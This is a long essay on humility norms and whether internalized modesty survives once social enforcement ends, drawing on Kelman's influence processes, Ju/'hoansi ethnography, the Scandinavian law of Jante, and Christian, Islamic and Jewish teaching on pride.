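# Internalized humility norms and whether they outlast the loss of social enforcement

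## What humility norms require and what counts as internalizing one

A humility norm is a shared rule against boasting, claiming superiority over other people, or treating them as inferiors. Many societies and religions have such rules and enforce them socially, by approving of people who follow them and ridiculing, excluding or punishing people who don't. A person internalizes a norm when they come to follow it for its own sake, without expecting reward or punishment. It matters whether an internalized humility norm survives without social enforcement, because people who gain power may no longer be subject to it. The question also matters for artificial intelligence, since a machine with human-like social drives might one day not need anyone's approval.

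The !Kung, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari Desert who now prefer their own name, Ju/'hoansi, have an unusually explicit humility norm. A man called /gaugo explained it to the anthropologist Richard Lee, who reported it in *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (1969). A hunter who has killed something large must not come home and announce it. He sits in silence until somebody asks what he saw that day, then answers that he is no good at hunting and saw nothing at all, "just a little tiny one". /gaugo then smiles to himself because he knows the man has killed something big.

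So the rule governs what the hunter may say, and everyone understands what he means. But when Lee asked another hunter, Tomazo, why people then insult the meat as well, his answer was about how the hunter sees himself. A young man who kills a lot of meat comes to think of himself as a chief and of everyone else as "his servants or inferiors", Tomazo said, and someday his pride will make him kill somebody.

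### Four things a humility norm can require

/gaugo's rule requires only display modesty, which means not announcing one's merits, whatever one privately thinks of them. Tomazo's worry extends to three further kinds of humility. Belief modesty is holding a low or moderate opinion of one's own merits. Rank indifference is caring little about standing above other people. Equal regard is treating others as having equal claims, whatever their abilities.

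A person can easily have one of these without the others. The hunter who mutters about a little tiny one may know that he is the best shot in camp, in which case he has display modesty without belief modesty. A poor hunter with an accurate, low opinion of his own skill may still badly want to be chief. A recluse who thinks most people are fools may have no wish to rank above them, yet be unwilling to hear their side of a dispute.

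A high opinion of oneself is also compatible with treating people well. Kim and Sahlstein Parcell (2022), in *Construct-Validating Humility*, describe a renowned doctor who knows she is talented at diagnosis, yet feels humbled by the technician who repairs an appliance in minutes. They count her as humble because they define humility as accurate self-assessment together with open-mindedness and egalitarianism. They distinguish this from self-deprecation, which they say is often a tactic, because only someone who knows she is superior can deliberately underrate herself. Their egalitarianism differs slightly from equal regard, because it rests on the belief that everyone has different but equally valuable talents. That belief could turn out false, and equal regard doesn't depend on it. The doctor could decide that the technician is worse than she is at everything, including repairs, and still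 think he should not have to wait longer than she does to see a dentist.

Researchers do not distinguish these contents consistently. *The virtue of temperance*, a review of the neurobiology of self-restraint, treats modesty as a quality that shows in behaviour and humility as an inward one. In *Similar or Different Effects?*, a study of job performance, managers rated their subordinates' modesty on three items: avoiding attention, keeping a low profile, and having no interest in fame. The first two are display modesty, and the last is closer to rank indifference. When McElroy-Heltzel and co-authors reviewed 22 measures in *Embarrassment of riches in the measurement of humility*, researchers had yet to reconcile the definitions. A reported rise or fall in "humility" therefore means little until one has looked at the items.

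### Kelman's three processes

A hunter may keep quiet about his kill for different reasons, and the reason determines whether he stays quiet when circumstances change. The standard classification of these reasons comes from social psychologist Herbert Kelman's *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958).

In compliance, a person goes along to get a good reaction from others or avoid a bad one. The hunter keeps quiet because people would laugh at him if he boasted. In identification, he goes along because the behaviour belongs to a relationship or role that is part of how he sees himself. He is a man of this camp, and men of this camp don't boast. He believes in what he is doing, and would do it whether or not a particular neighbour was listening. In internalization, he accepts the behaviour because it fits his own values, such as when he thinks boasting is a bad way to treat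 people.

Kelman (1961), in *Processes of Opinion Change*, predicted when people would perform a behaviour adopted through compliance, identification or internalization. A complying person performs it only under surveillance, which includes cases where the other party is absent but likely to find out. Someone who identifies performs it when the relationship is salient, meaning that the situation has brought the role to mind, perhaps without the person noticing. Someone who has internalized it performs it whenever the issue touches the underlying values, though other values may outweigh them. Kelman also predicted that compliance ends when the behaviour stops being the best path to social rewards, and that identification ends when the behaviour stops sustaining a relationship the person finds satisfying.

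Kelman tested the predictions about performance in an experiment he later summarized in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006). Black college freshmen heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker came across as controlling rewards and punishments, another as attractive, another as credible, and a control speaker as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one that the speaker would see, one that he would not see but that kept him salient, and one that he would not see and that did not keep him salient. The powerful speaker changed attitudes only on the questionnaire he would see, the attractive speaker only when he was salient, and the credible speaker on all three questionnaires. The result is clear, but it concerns opinions about public policy after a single recording, not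 modesty or a norm absorbed over a childhood.

In an earlier experiment, Kelman had seventh-graders listen to a message about comic books that they disagreed with and then write essays. The group given strong instructions and an assured reward for agreeing conformed most in their essays, but their private attitudes changed less than those of the group given more freedom. Heavy enforcement of humility norms may similarly produce modest behavior but little internalization.

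Identification deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it looks like internalization from outside. Kish Bar-On and Lamm (2023), in *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology in the evolution of human groups*, contrast two accounts of why people follow norms. In the first, people internalize norms early, and the norms become goals in themselves that are slow and difficult to change. In the second, from social identity theory, people follow a group's norms to confirm that they belong to it, and they switch quickly when they join a different group. If a man with lifelong modest habits moves to a city of self-promoters and is promoting himself within a year, he had probably identified with his old group rather than internalized its norm of modesty.

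Kelman's sense of internalization is looser than the one at the start of this section. He held that people will drop even an internalized behaviour if it no longer seems the best way to serve their values. Suppose the hunter keeps quiet because he values peace in the camp. If he moves somewhere boasting doesn't start fights, he can boast with a clear conscience without changing his values. To stay modest there, he needs a personal norm against boasting, meaning a private view that it is wrong, as distinct from a view about what other people expect or what keeps the peace.

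### Three ways enforcement can end

Enforcement of a norm can stop because nobody sees the act, nobody can punish it, or the agent does not care what others think.

Lee was hard to punish, but he was not indifferent to what others thought. He was the only source of tobacco in a thousand square miles, he sometimes cut people off for not cooperating, and he knew that in any conflict he "held all the cards". Yet when his hosts spent ten days mocking the ox he had bought them for Christmas, it nearly ruined the holiday for him. They had no material power over him, but their ridicule worked because he minded it. Disapproval is itself a punishment for anyone who cares about other people's opinion, so power protects such a person fully only when others no longer dare to express disapproval, whereas an indifferent agent isn't punished by it even when people speak freely.

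The table below shows what to expect from each of Kelman's processes under each of the three endings. The "unobserved" column follows his own predictions. He did not test the expectations in the other two columns, which extend his rules about when people give up a behaviour.

| Source of the modesty | Unobserved | Unpunishable | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Stops | Stops, unless the person still wants approval | Stops |
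| Identification | Continues while the role is in mind | Continues while the relationship matters | Stops once the relationship no longer matters |
| Internalization | Continues where the value is relevant | Continues where the value is relevant | Continues, if the value does not itself depend on others' opinion |

Most experiments on norms without enforcement remove the observer, since that is easy to do in a laboratory. But an unobserved person still cares what others think. A hunter alone with his kill has to return to camp that evening. He may stay modest because he imagines his companions laughing at him, half expects them to find out if he boasts, or is used to his role in the camp. Indifference to their opinion would remove all of these motives, so modesty in private doesn't show that a person would stay modest without caring what others think. It is safer to infer that someone who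 drops his modesty as soon as nobody is looking was probably only complying, and there is little reason to expect him to be more modest once he stops caring.

Display modesty adds a complication because a boast, unlike a theft, needs a listener. The nearest thing to an unobserved boast is an anonymous one. An agent that is indifferent to admiration also has no reason to seek it, so it might never boast, whether or not anyone had taught it a humility norm. The absence of boasting would then tell us almost nothing about how it would treat people.

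### What would count as evidence

To show that modesty had outlasted enforcement, a researcher would want to observe someone who had once been held to a humility norm, knew it was no longer enforced, and still stood to gain from dropping it. An example would be the best hunter in a camp that can no longer do without him, who for years goes on taking an ordinary share of the meat and giving bad hunters an equal say in where to camp next. That would be good evidence that he regards the others as equals even though they can't punish him, particularly if equally powerful men from places without the norm behaved worse. It wouldn't show that he would act the same way if he didn't care what the camp thought of him, since he may simply like being liked. Showing that would require independent evidence that he didn't care, and it is hard to say what that evidence would be in an ordinary adult.

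Asking him whether he is humble is a poor substitute. Kim and Sahlstein Parcell point out that narcissists who are conscious of how they look may claim humility on a questionnaire, while humble people may describe themselves modestly and score too low, so the two groups can get similar scores. Many respondents also take "humble" to mean self-deprecating, and so answer a different question. *Humility* (2013), a review of the field, adds that social norms discourage claiming humility for oneself, though not attributing it to others. This is a particular problem here because filling in a questionnaire is itself a kind of self-presentation, to which the humility norm applies. The answers are therefore given under social enforcement, when the question is whether the norm lasts without it.

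Reports from acquaintances help somewhat. In *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility*, self-ratings correlated with informants' ratings at .47 on intellectual modesty and at .28 to .34 on the other three subscales, although the informants had known the participants for 14 years on average. But acquaintances see only what a person does in company. Measures of behaviour would be better, but they have developed much more slowly than questionnaires, as Van Tongeren, Ng and colleagues (2023) observe in *Behavioral measures of humility*.

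### Is modesty a social norm or a moral one?

Some norms may be easier to internalize than others. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls a rule a social norm if people prefer to follow it on condition that most others around them follow it and think they ought to. People are motivated to follow a moral norm whatever others do or expect. If her distinction is sharp, then of the two, only moral norms should outlast enforcement.

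Deutchman and Yang (2026) surveyed 535 Americans online about this in *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*. Each participant rated eight behaviours, four that people should do and four that they should avoid, from one of five domains: convention, fairness, harm, generosity or purity. They reported how far they would act from personal choice rather than because others expected it, how important the behaviour was to them, and whether an audience would change what they did. Participants generally reported internalizing harm norms the most and conventions among the least. For things people should do, they rated their motivation to follow harm norms about 10 points closer to personal choice than for conventions, on a 100-point scale, and 18 points closer than for fairness. They rated fairness as very important but described their motives for it as the most external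 of all. Deutchman and Yang conclude that social and moral norms differ by degree.

These are self-reports, with the weaknesses just described, and the questions about audiences worked so badly that the study draws no firm conclusion from them. Modesty was not among the five domains, so its place has to be inferred. Display modesty seems to be near the conventional end, because how much self-praise is too much varies from place to place, and keeping quiet is a greater disadvantage where everyone else is boasting. Equal regard is closer to fairness, which in this study behaved more like a social norm than most moral philosophers would expect. Humility norms are also mostly prohibitions, and participants' motivation to follow prohibitions did not differ detectably between harm and convention.

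However, in an exploratory analysis, part of the gap in motivation between harm norms and conventions was associated with how harmful people thought the behaviour was. Tomazo objected that boasting ends in a killing. People who learn the norm along with that reason may hold it more firmly than people who learn it as good manners.

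## How groups punish boasting

A successful Ju/'hoansi hunter faces ridicule whether or not he boasts. Lee faced the same ridicule over his Christmas ox, although it weighed about 1,200 pounds and, by his estimate, would give each of the 150 expected guests at least four pounds of meat. The day the news spread, a woman named Ben!a asked him whether he expected them to eat "that bag of bones". /gaugo listed, family by family, the seven camps that the animal would fail to feed. A Tswana cattle owner whom Lee considered impartial told him privately that it was thin, and an old man warned that so little meat would start a fight.

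Lee looked for a second animal, found none, lost his temper a few times, and finally said, in the local idiom, that he was poor and blind and that they would eat the ox anyway. Ben!a then offered some rare comfort by telling him the bones would make a good soup. On Christmas morning, /gaugo cut into the breast and exposed about two inches of fat. /gaugo kept insisting the ox was a wreck, and everyone but Lee rolled on the ground laughing.

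If a hunter misses, his companions laugh at him for the rest of the day, and if he hits, they complain while eating the animal that it is worthless. /gaugo told Lee that when the people who have come to carry the meat complain about being dragged out for a pile of bones, the hunter has to agree and suggest cooking the liver and leaving the rest for the hyenas. Then they butcher the animal, carry it home and eat it. Tomazo, who feared that a good hunter would come to see other people as his servants, said the insults "cool his heart and make him gentle".

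These insults are a precaution. They follow any large kill, even when the hunter is modest, and by joining in he shows that he will put up with being treated like everyone else. Lee's account of the ox contains little about how groups punish a man who has actually started to behave like a chief.

### Who criticizes whom

*Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (Wiessner, 2005) draws on Wiessner's notes from 308 conversations among groups of more than three people, 152 in Botswana in 1974 and 156 in Namibia in 1996–1997. Criticism came up in 171 conversations (56%) and praise in 22 (7%). Only one person received praise for generosity. Wiessner suggests that praise threatens equality, because even a "thank you" for meat implies that sharing is more than routine.

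Big-shot behaviour, as she calls it, is the offence closest to breaking a humility norm. It made up 29 of the 235 issues that drew criticism, fewer than neglect of kin (43) or repeated stinginess, greed or laziness (32), and slightly more than troublemaking (27). Groups of three or more people delivered the criticism in all 29 instances, whereas individuals acting alone made 31 of the 43 complaints about neglected kin. A neglected parent's grievance is private, but big-shot behaviour annoys everybody in the camp. Men and women were equally likely to punish big shots, although women took the lead over stinginess and men over land and politics.

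Her figures on who was targeted cover all offences, not just boasting. Men were the targets in 110 of 138 cases, partly because they were more likely to act like big shots. Camp members considered about a quarter of the adults "strong", usually because they were good at things like hunting, healing, music or mediation. The strong drew criticism about twice as often as average people, and weaker people felt free to criticize them to their faces. Unmarried young adults drew the most criticism of any age group, and the elderly drew almost none.

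Everyone present in the camp joined in only 43 of the 128 cases of group criticism. In the other cases, some people sat quietly or talked about something else, in part so that the target would have enough friends left to stay, since a small camp can't easily replace a member. Nobody punished them for holding back, and Wiessner never saw such punishment in all her years with the Ju/'hoansi. The most respected person in the camp stayed out of the criticism in 28 of the 45 cases where that person was present.

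Wiessner did not sample at random, and one offence could set off several conversations, so the 29 instances may involve far fewer big shots. Still, the big shot faced a group in every instance, which is striking.

### From mockery to killing

Mockery usually comes first. Jokes and pantomime, used largely on big shots, made up 22% of the cases of punishment. Outright criticism made up 41%, harsh criticism 35%, and criticism with violence 2%. Everyone understood that worse would follow if the target ignored the jokes. Wiessner describes two men who ignored them and faced harsh criticism over the following days. People refused to share meat with one, who left for a few weeks until tempers cooled. The other slaughtered one of his few cows and shared it widely.

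Her conversations record only two ostracisms, both over sexual conduct. The main source on the harshest punishments is a cross-cultural survey that the anthropologist Christopher Boehm published in 1993, which P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* quotes at length. Boehm argued that egalitarian peoples keep their leaders down on purpose. He called this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers dominate the leader. Earlier anthropologists had mostly attributed equality in small societies to circumstances rather than intent, noting for instance that nomads cannot carry enough to get rich, but Boehm pointed out that many egalitarian peoples are not nomads.

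SIUE's *BOEHM*, a university teaching summary of Boehm's work, lists the ways groups punish an overbearing man. They greet him coolly, criticize and ridicule him, disobey his orders, ostracize him, leave him behind, expel him, or kill him. According to Boehm's 1993 survey, Aboriginal groups in parts of Arnhem Land got rid of aggressive men who tried to dominate them. The Iliaura of Australia handed a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic to another group's vengeance party. A Yaruro chief in South America was killed for making his own deals with outsiders, and !Kung communities may execute "extremely aggressive men". Boehm set aside the Gebusi of New Guinea, who kill supposed sorcerers, because their ethnographer doubted that they consciously targeted aggressive people.

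The offence in these cases was aggression or self-dealing, and none of the men died merely for boasting. Tomazo thought a proud hunter would eventually kill somebody, which shows that the Ju/'hoansi see the insults as a way to prevent violence. The fear is reasonable in a camp full of weapons, but nobody has counted how many boastful hunters turn violent, so it is unclear whether boasting is a good warning sign.

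Boehm's examples also can't show how common it is for a whole group to punish someone. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues coded 3,961 ethnographic passages from 60 largely nonindustrial societies for *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*. They looked at norms of every kind, not just modesty, and counted gossip and ridicule as punishment. They estimate that people other than the victim punished offenders in about 94% of the societies, while victims retaliated directly in about 67%. So the Ju/'hoansi are not unusual in having bystanders punish offenders, though they may be unusual in how much of that punishment they direct at people who show off.

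### What the target does next

Across all the offences in Wiessner's study, 39% of criticisms drew no visible response, and she estimates that only a third of those changed the person's behaviour. In another 13% of cases, the target took corrective action or considered it. Criticism from a group drew no visible response 30% of the time, compared with 63% for criticism from an individual. Apologies were rare, and four of the eight people who argued back ended up in a fight.

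A person who is criticized can also give in without admitting fault. One respected leader, one of the few cattle owners in his area, sat silently through extensive criticism for acting like a big shot and failing to share meat. He then said that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it, and shared out the meat.

Strong people generally took mockery with good humour, and sometimes got drunk or made fools of themselves to remain "one of the boys". They kept their good reputations, and Wiessner suggests that some criticism even helped them by giving an impression of equality where ability and influence were unequal. These people showed the camp outward modesty and a willingness to be laughed at. It is doubtful that they cared any less about rank, since Wiessner credits punishment with keeping people equal "despite tendencies to show off", and notes that offenders often broke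 the same norm again for years.

That looks more like compliance than internalization, but the counts are a biased sample because people who had thoroughly internalized the norm would rarely need criticizing and so would rarely be among the targets.

### Jante and the tall poppy

The best-known humility norm in Europe comes from Aksel Sandemose's satirical novel *A Fugitive Crosses His Tracks* (1933). It describes Jante, a small Danish town based on Sandemose's own, where nobody is anonymous. The townspeople live by ten unwritten rules. You are not to think that you are anything special, that you are as good as us, smarter than us, or better than us, that you know more or matter more than us, or that you are good at anything. You are not to laugh at us, or to think that anyone cares about you or that you can teach us anything.

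Nine of the ten rules of Jante govern thoughts, and only the ban on laughing governs behaviour. A Ju/'hoansi hunter may know that he has killed a large animal as long as he calls it tiny, but a citizen of Jante must not even think well of himself. The rules also go beyond equality, because a person who may not think he is as good as his neighbours has to think he is worse. That takes belief modesty so far that the belief is wrong, and it is hardly equal regard if the neighbours are exempt.

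Neighbours cannot see thoughts, so they need another way to control people. Sandemose describes one in an eleventh rule, the town's penal code: "Perhaps you don't think we know a few things about you?" The narrator explains that this could be an accusation of anything, with unspecified penalties to follow, and that it was useful for extortion. By making people feel watched, the rule extends what Kelman calls surveillance, and with it compliance, well beyond what the neighbours can observe.

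Sandemose did not claim to have invented the attitude, and wrote in 1955 that readers from several Danish and Norwegian towns had recognized their own towns in his description. *Jantelov* is now an everyday word in Scandinavia for what nordics.info calls a "mean and disdainful attitude to extraordinary achievements". In *Janteloven in Denmark and Norway*, Gurova, Taratonkina and Avakova (2024) treat it as part of both countries' cultural code. The Swedish actor Alexander Skarsgård said on an American talk show in 2018 that *Jantelov* kept him from boasting about his Emmy and Golden Globe.

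Trotter, in *Breaking the law of Jante*, objects that people credit the attitude for Scandinavian equality on the basis of anecdote, with little critical appraisal, and notes that other places have their own versions, such as the Scottish put-down "ah kent his faither" (I knew his father). The novel may also have strengthened the attitude it mocked. Czarniawska (2023), in *The Law of Jante in a Local Translation*, argues that ideas from fiction pass into popular culture and from there into social practice. A Norwegian who names the law of Jante while teasing a colleague may be following an old norm or quoting a famous book. The phrase's popularity doesn't show which, or how highly Norwegians rate themselves in private.

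Since the 1980s, Australians and New Zealanders have used "cutting down the tall poppy" to mean turning on someone who has had notable public success. A few studies in New Zealand link the habit to less entrepreneurship and risk-taking. The Ju/'hoansi evidence doesn't show this drawback, perhaps because a hunter still has to hunt even when his companions insult his meat.

### What a boast costs among students

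People think less of American university students who boast. *New research suggests women strategically use modesty to avoid backlash* (Petrova, 2026) reports two experiments by Krystal Duarte, Jaimie Arona Krems and Jennifer Byrd-Craven. In the first, 838 undergraduates imagined complimenting someone of their own sex on appearance, expertise, niceness or success at work. They then rated the person for arrogance, warmth and friendliness after each of four replies: boasting, a plain thank-you, returning the compliment, or attributing the success to luck.

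Men and women both disliked boasting, but women rated the boaster as far more arrogant and less warm than men did. Returning the compliment earned the best ratings, and a plain thank-you fell in between. Attributing success to luck was rated surprisingly poorly, and the researchers suspect this is because it sounds like rejecting a friendly gesture. The self-belittling that a Ju/'hoansi hunter's companions expect of him would therefore be a mistake here. People have to learn display modesty locally, and someone who applies one group's version in another can cause offence while trying to be humble.

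In the second experiment, 505 undergraduates imagined receiving a compliment and chose a reply. Women chose modest replies, especially returning the compliment, more often than men. They expected a boast to make them look arrogant, cold and unlikable, and expected the harshest judgement for boasting about their looks.

The researchers conclude that women use modesty strategically, but the results also fit another explanation. A woman who returns compliments because she thinks boasting is wrong would probably also expect other women to dislike it, so her expectation doesn't show that she is modest because she fears the penalty. Testing her motive would require removing the penalty and checking whether the modesty disappeared too. Each judge in the experiments was also the same sex as the target, so the results cannot show whether women are harsher on boasting in general or only on boasting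 by other women. The scenarios were written, so nobody could soften a boast with a smile.

### The enforcers have to be stronger

Killing, exclusion and the milder sanctions backed by the threat of them work only while the punishers are together stronger than the person they punish. Boehm points out in his 1993 survey that a whole community can readily kill someone who has no bodyguards or loyal police force. Weapons help because they let a group kill a strong man at little risk to any one member. Wiessner adds that it is harder for a despot to build up the power to retaliate where everyone can be punished.

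Boehm (2000) generalizes this in *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control*. He holds that humans have an innate tendency to form dominance hierarchies, and that a group stays equal only while a large coalition of its ordinary members dominates the would-be bullies. Otherwise it develops marked differences of status and strong leaders. His evidence is that mobile hunter-gatherers everywhere insist on equality, whereas settled peoples often keep it for a time and then develop chiefdoms. He infers from living foragers and apes that prehistoric bands followed the same pattern, but this is conjecture. Leaders don't always take power by force. Boehm grants that a good leader brings obvious benefits to a larger group, so people may stop enforcing the norm because they want the leader.

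A leader in a small group can also keep his position without bodyguards if he is useful enough. One village leader in Wiessner's study had won his position through hunting, healing, music and mediation, but grew self-centred as he aged. Some of the villagers spent months trying to depose him, and talked a lot about how much tea and sugar he secretly consumed. But each time his standing was about to fall to a new low, he killed and shared a large animal or performed brilliantly for tourists, and regained his influence. He died before they could remove him.

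Enforcers can also become too weak to act against anybody. Wiessner reports that Ju/'hoansi homicide rose enormously between 1993 and 2003, amid rapid change and the arrival of alcohol. Other serious breaches of norms also increased, and offenders faced few consequences because punishing them had become too dangerous. This evidence concerns norms in general, and violence in particular, but a camp too afraid to confront killers is unlikely to do much about boasting.

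Lee was an unusual case because his hosts could never use the harsher sanctions on him. When the old man warned of a fight over the ox, he added, "I don't mean fight you, /ontah; you are a white man." (/ontah was Lee's local name.) His hosts could not starve him either, since he kept two months' worth of canned food, so they could only ridicule him.

### Envy or self-protection?

A critic would call much of this envy, in which people who shoot badly insult a man who shoots well and justify it as equality. If that is right, a capable person who escapes the group's control has every reason to drop its humility norm, because the norm only served other people's resentment.

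Boehm argues that people dislike being dominated and that humility norms protect them from it. Foragers also had a practical reason to suppress bullies. Large game comes in irregularly, so everyone depends on sharing it, and a dominant man who took most of the meat would ruin the arrangement. On this account, the camp needs good hunters but strongly objects when one gives orders.

If envy drives the punishment, groups should target anyone who has more, whereas if self-protection drives it, they should target people who hoard or claim authority. Wiessner's evidence mostly favours self-protection. The Ju/'hoansi accept that some people will own more than others once they have met their obligations. Jealousy over possessions produced 15 of the 235 issues, some of them false accusations of greed or big-shot behaviour. Others eventually told the complainers to be quiet, whereas a group motivated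 purely by envy would have joined in the complaints.

Envy still plays a part. Competition and jealousy seem to lie behind a larger share of Ju/'hoansi gossip, perhaps 30%. Self-protection also explains the rules of Jante poorly, since thinking you are as good as your neighbours doesn't make you a tyrant, and it has little to do with how students judge a reply to a compliment. People can also cut down the successful in order to dominate. The image of tall poppies comes from Livy's story of Tarquinius, king of Rome, whose son had gained control of the city of Gabii and sent to ask what he should do next. The king silently knocked the heads off the tallest poppies in his garden, and the son understood that he was to kill the city's leading men.

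Even where people enforce modesty to protect themselves, they may not be humble. SIUE's summary of Boehm gives their guiding maxim as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." A hunter who mocks his rival's kill to avoid being dominated objects to the rival's rank but would gladly hold it himself. If he later acquired the bodyguards, his reason for enforcing modesty would give him no reason to practise it. Tomazo's reason for enforcing modesty might also lead him to practise it, if he came to fear what pride would do to his own heart as well as to other men's.

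## Religious teaching against pride

A Ju/'hoansi camp can ridicule only the pride it sees, and it can restrain a big shot only while the rest of the camp is stronger than he is. Judaism, Christianity and Islam teach that God knows what people privately think of themselves, so he can hold them to belief modesty as well as display modesty. They also teach that he can punish even the most powerful king, so a believer who comes to rule everyone around him still has a superior.

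Religious writers dealt with humility directly and at length, whereas the experiments on believers mostly measure honesty or generosity.

### Pride without an audience

Augustine wrote in *City of God* that Adam and Eve were already corrupt when they ate the forbidden fruit, because pride had turned them away from God. He defined pride as a craving for undue exaltation, which happens when the soul abandons God and "becomes a kind of end to itself". In his view, eating the fruit only exposed this corruption. He thought an open sin could do a proud person good by making him dissatisfied with himself, and that the apostle Peter was healthier when he wept than when he was sure of himself.

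On this account, a person can be proud without boasting or even comparing himself with anyone. The norm still applies to someone who needs nobody's approval, including God's, because his satisfaction with himself is what makes him proud.

Thomas Aquinas, in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 translation), treated humility mainly as restraint of the desire for things beyond one's limits, which requires knowing those limits. He considered outward signs secondary and followed Augustine in calling a mere pretence of humility "grievous pride". Under the heading *Pride*, he defined pride as a disordered desire for one's own excellence and listed four forms of it, taken from Pope Gregory the Great. A proud man may think that his good qualities come from himself, or that God gave them to him because he deserved them. He may boast of qualities he doesn't have, or look down on others and want to seem the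 only one with his gifts. Aquinas also quoted Augustine's remark that proud people hate being equal to others under God and want to dominate them in his place, which comes close to condemning people who lack equal regard for others.

Paul's instruction to esteem others as better than oneself seems to require talented people to believe something false. Aquinas answered that a man should compare his own faults with whatever God has given his neighbour. He need not rank the gifts God gave him below his neighbour's gifts, or consider himself a worse sinner than everyone else. A brilliant doctor can therefore be humble while knowing that she is brilliant, provided she credits God for it. This reasoning works only if someone above her gave her the ability. Aquinas accepted that humility therefore does not suit God's divine nature, since God has no superior, and suits him only in the human nature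 he took on as Christ.

The Muslim theologian Ghazzali, in *The Revival of Religious Learnings*, separated three things that English speakers tend to call pride. *Kibr* is an inner feeling of superiority over other people, *takabbur* is the behaviour that expresses it, and *ujb* is self-admiration, which does not require comparison with anyone else. Recognizing one's own good quality is none of these, but it becomes *kibr* when a person also delights in the quality and thinks himself better than others because of it.

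Ghazzali condemned pride partly because greatness belongs to God, so that a proud man resembles a slave who puts on the king's crown and sits on his throne. He also objected, more practically, that a proud man won't listen to correction and so cuts himself off from the truth. The first of his five tests for hidden pride is whether you can accept a friend's opinion in an argument when the friend is right. His main example of pride is the devil, who refused God's order to bow to Adam because God had made him from fire and Adam only from clay.

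Ghazzali's cure for pride combines knowledge with action. The proud man should reflect that he began as a drop of semen, cannot prevent his own illnesses and will end as food for worms. He should also act humbly, above all in prayer, which made Arabs who had never bowed to anybody put their heads on the ground. Ghazzali thought the powerful needed humility as much as anyone, and he told stories of humble rulers. In one, the caliph Omar ibn Abdul Aziz had a guest one night when the lamp ran low, and he refilled it himself rather than wake his servant. He remarked that he was the same Omar afterwards as before. Such stories show what pious Muslims admired in a ruler, but they are poor evidence of how rulers usually behaved.

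### Maimonides's exception

The Jewish philosopher Maimonides taught that for most traits, the right amount is midway between two extremes. In *Hilkhot De'ot*, his laws of character, he advised people to be neither quick to anger nor incapable of it, and neither frivolous nor gloomy. A person develops a moderate disposition by repeating the actions that go with it until they come easily and become a fixed part of his character. Someone who has gone to one extreme should practise the other for a while. An arrogant man should sit below everyone else, wear old and ragged clothes that make people despise him, and put up with their insults until the arrogance has gone. He seeks out this contempt as a treatment, whereas the Ju/'hoansi insult a successful hunter whether he likes it or not.

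Maimonides first applied the rule of the mean to pride, as he did to other traits, calling a moderately humble person wise and an extremely humble one a saint. But in the next chapter he made pride an exception and required everyone to be "lowly of spirit to the utmost". The two passages are hard to reconcile. His commentary on the Mishnah, the early collection of rabbinic law, suggests a reason for the stricter rule, that a person who stops at the edge of humility is still close enough to pride to slip into it. Ghazzali instead placed modesty midway between pride and what his translator calls meanness, or excessive self-abasement.

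Extreme humility can be harmful. In *The Revolutionary Idea of Humility*, published in Jewish Journal, Chaim Steinmetz recounts that the eleventh-century author Bachya ibn Pakuda thought himself unfit to write the book he had planned, but forced himself to write it because too many good works had been lost to such fears.

Steinmetz also quotes a story that Maimonides found in an older book. A pious man, asked to name the happiest day of his life, described lying among the baggage in the lowest part of a ship when a passenger, who thought little of him, urinated on him. The man rejoiced when he noticed that he felt no pain or anger at the disgrace. The philosopher Moshe Halbertal, whom Steinmetz cites, concludes that for Maimonides humility is indifference to honour rather than a low opinion of oneself. Halbertal adds that such people threaten any political order that controls the public through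 honour and shame.

The man on the ship appears to be both humble and indifferent to other people's opinion, so ridicule would not have affected him. But he still cared what God thought, and he was delighted with his own progress, which might have worried Augustine. He also called the passenger an "empty person", and the story contains little sign that he respected other people.

### Benedict's twelve steps

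The Rule that Benedict of Nursia wrote for monks in Italy in about 530 sets out an unusually explicit programme for making people humble. Its seventh chapter, available in English as *The Twelve Steps to Humility* (2012), describes a ladder that begins with fear. At the first step, the monk keeps hell in mind and remembers that God always sees him and knows his thoughts, and that angels report his actions at every hour.

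The next three steps train obedience. The monk stops trying to please himself, submits to a superior, and goes on submitting quietly when the orders are hard or even unjust. At the fifth step, he confesses his sinful thoughts and secret wrongdoing to the abbot. God already knew about these, but now the abbot, who can discipline him, does too.

The sixth and seventh steps concern the monk's opinion of himself. At the sixth, he accepts the most menial treatment and regards himself as a worthless workman. At the seventh, Benedict requires him to believe, not just say, that he is inferior to everyone. The remaining steps concern his conduct. He does only what the common rule and his superiors' example support, stays silent until asked a question, is slow to laugh, and speaks briefly and gently. At the twelfth, he keeps his head bowed wherever he is, including in the garden or on a journey, and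 imagines that he is already standing before God's judgement.

Benedict of Nursia wrote that a monk who has climbed all twelve steps of humility reaches a love of God that drives out fear. The monk now does without effort, "as though naturally, from habit", what he used to do in dread. Love for Christ, good habit and delight in virtue replace the fear of hell as his motives.

The first step relies on what Kelman called compliance, under constant surveillance. Delight in virtue looks like internalization. Love for Christ is closer to identification, since it depends on a relationship. Habit doesn't fit Kelman's scheme well, since a person may keep up a habit after forgetting any reason for it. Benedict thus expected several motives to replace fear, and a monk's loss of faith would not affect them all in the same way.

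Aquinas discussed these steps in reverse order, with the bowed head first and the fear of God last. He answered the objection that virtue should start on the inside by saying that it does when God gives humility as a grace, but that a person relying on his own efforts restrains his outward behaviour first and only later removes the inward root. Maimonides's advice to wear ragged clothes also assumes that outward practice can lead to inward humility. If that assumption is wrong, the practice produces only display modesty.

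The monks, as well as God, had a part in making a newcomer humble. Under chapter 58, excerpted in Medieval Sourcebook's *The Rule of St. Benedict*, he had to endure insults patiently for four or five days before the monks would let him in. An elder then watched how he bore shame and obeyed orders, while the monks read him the whole Rule three times over the course of a year. He was free to leave until he made his promise at the end of that year. Unlike a child mocked by his neighbours, a monk had therefore chosen his humiliations and knew what they were for. This choice may have mattered, given that Kelman's seventh-graders changed their private attitudes more when they had more choice.

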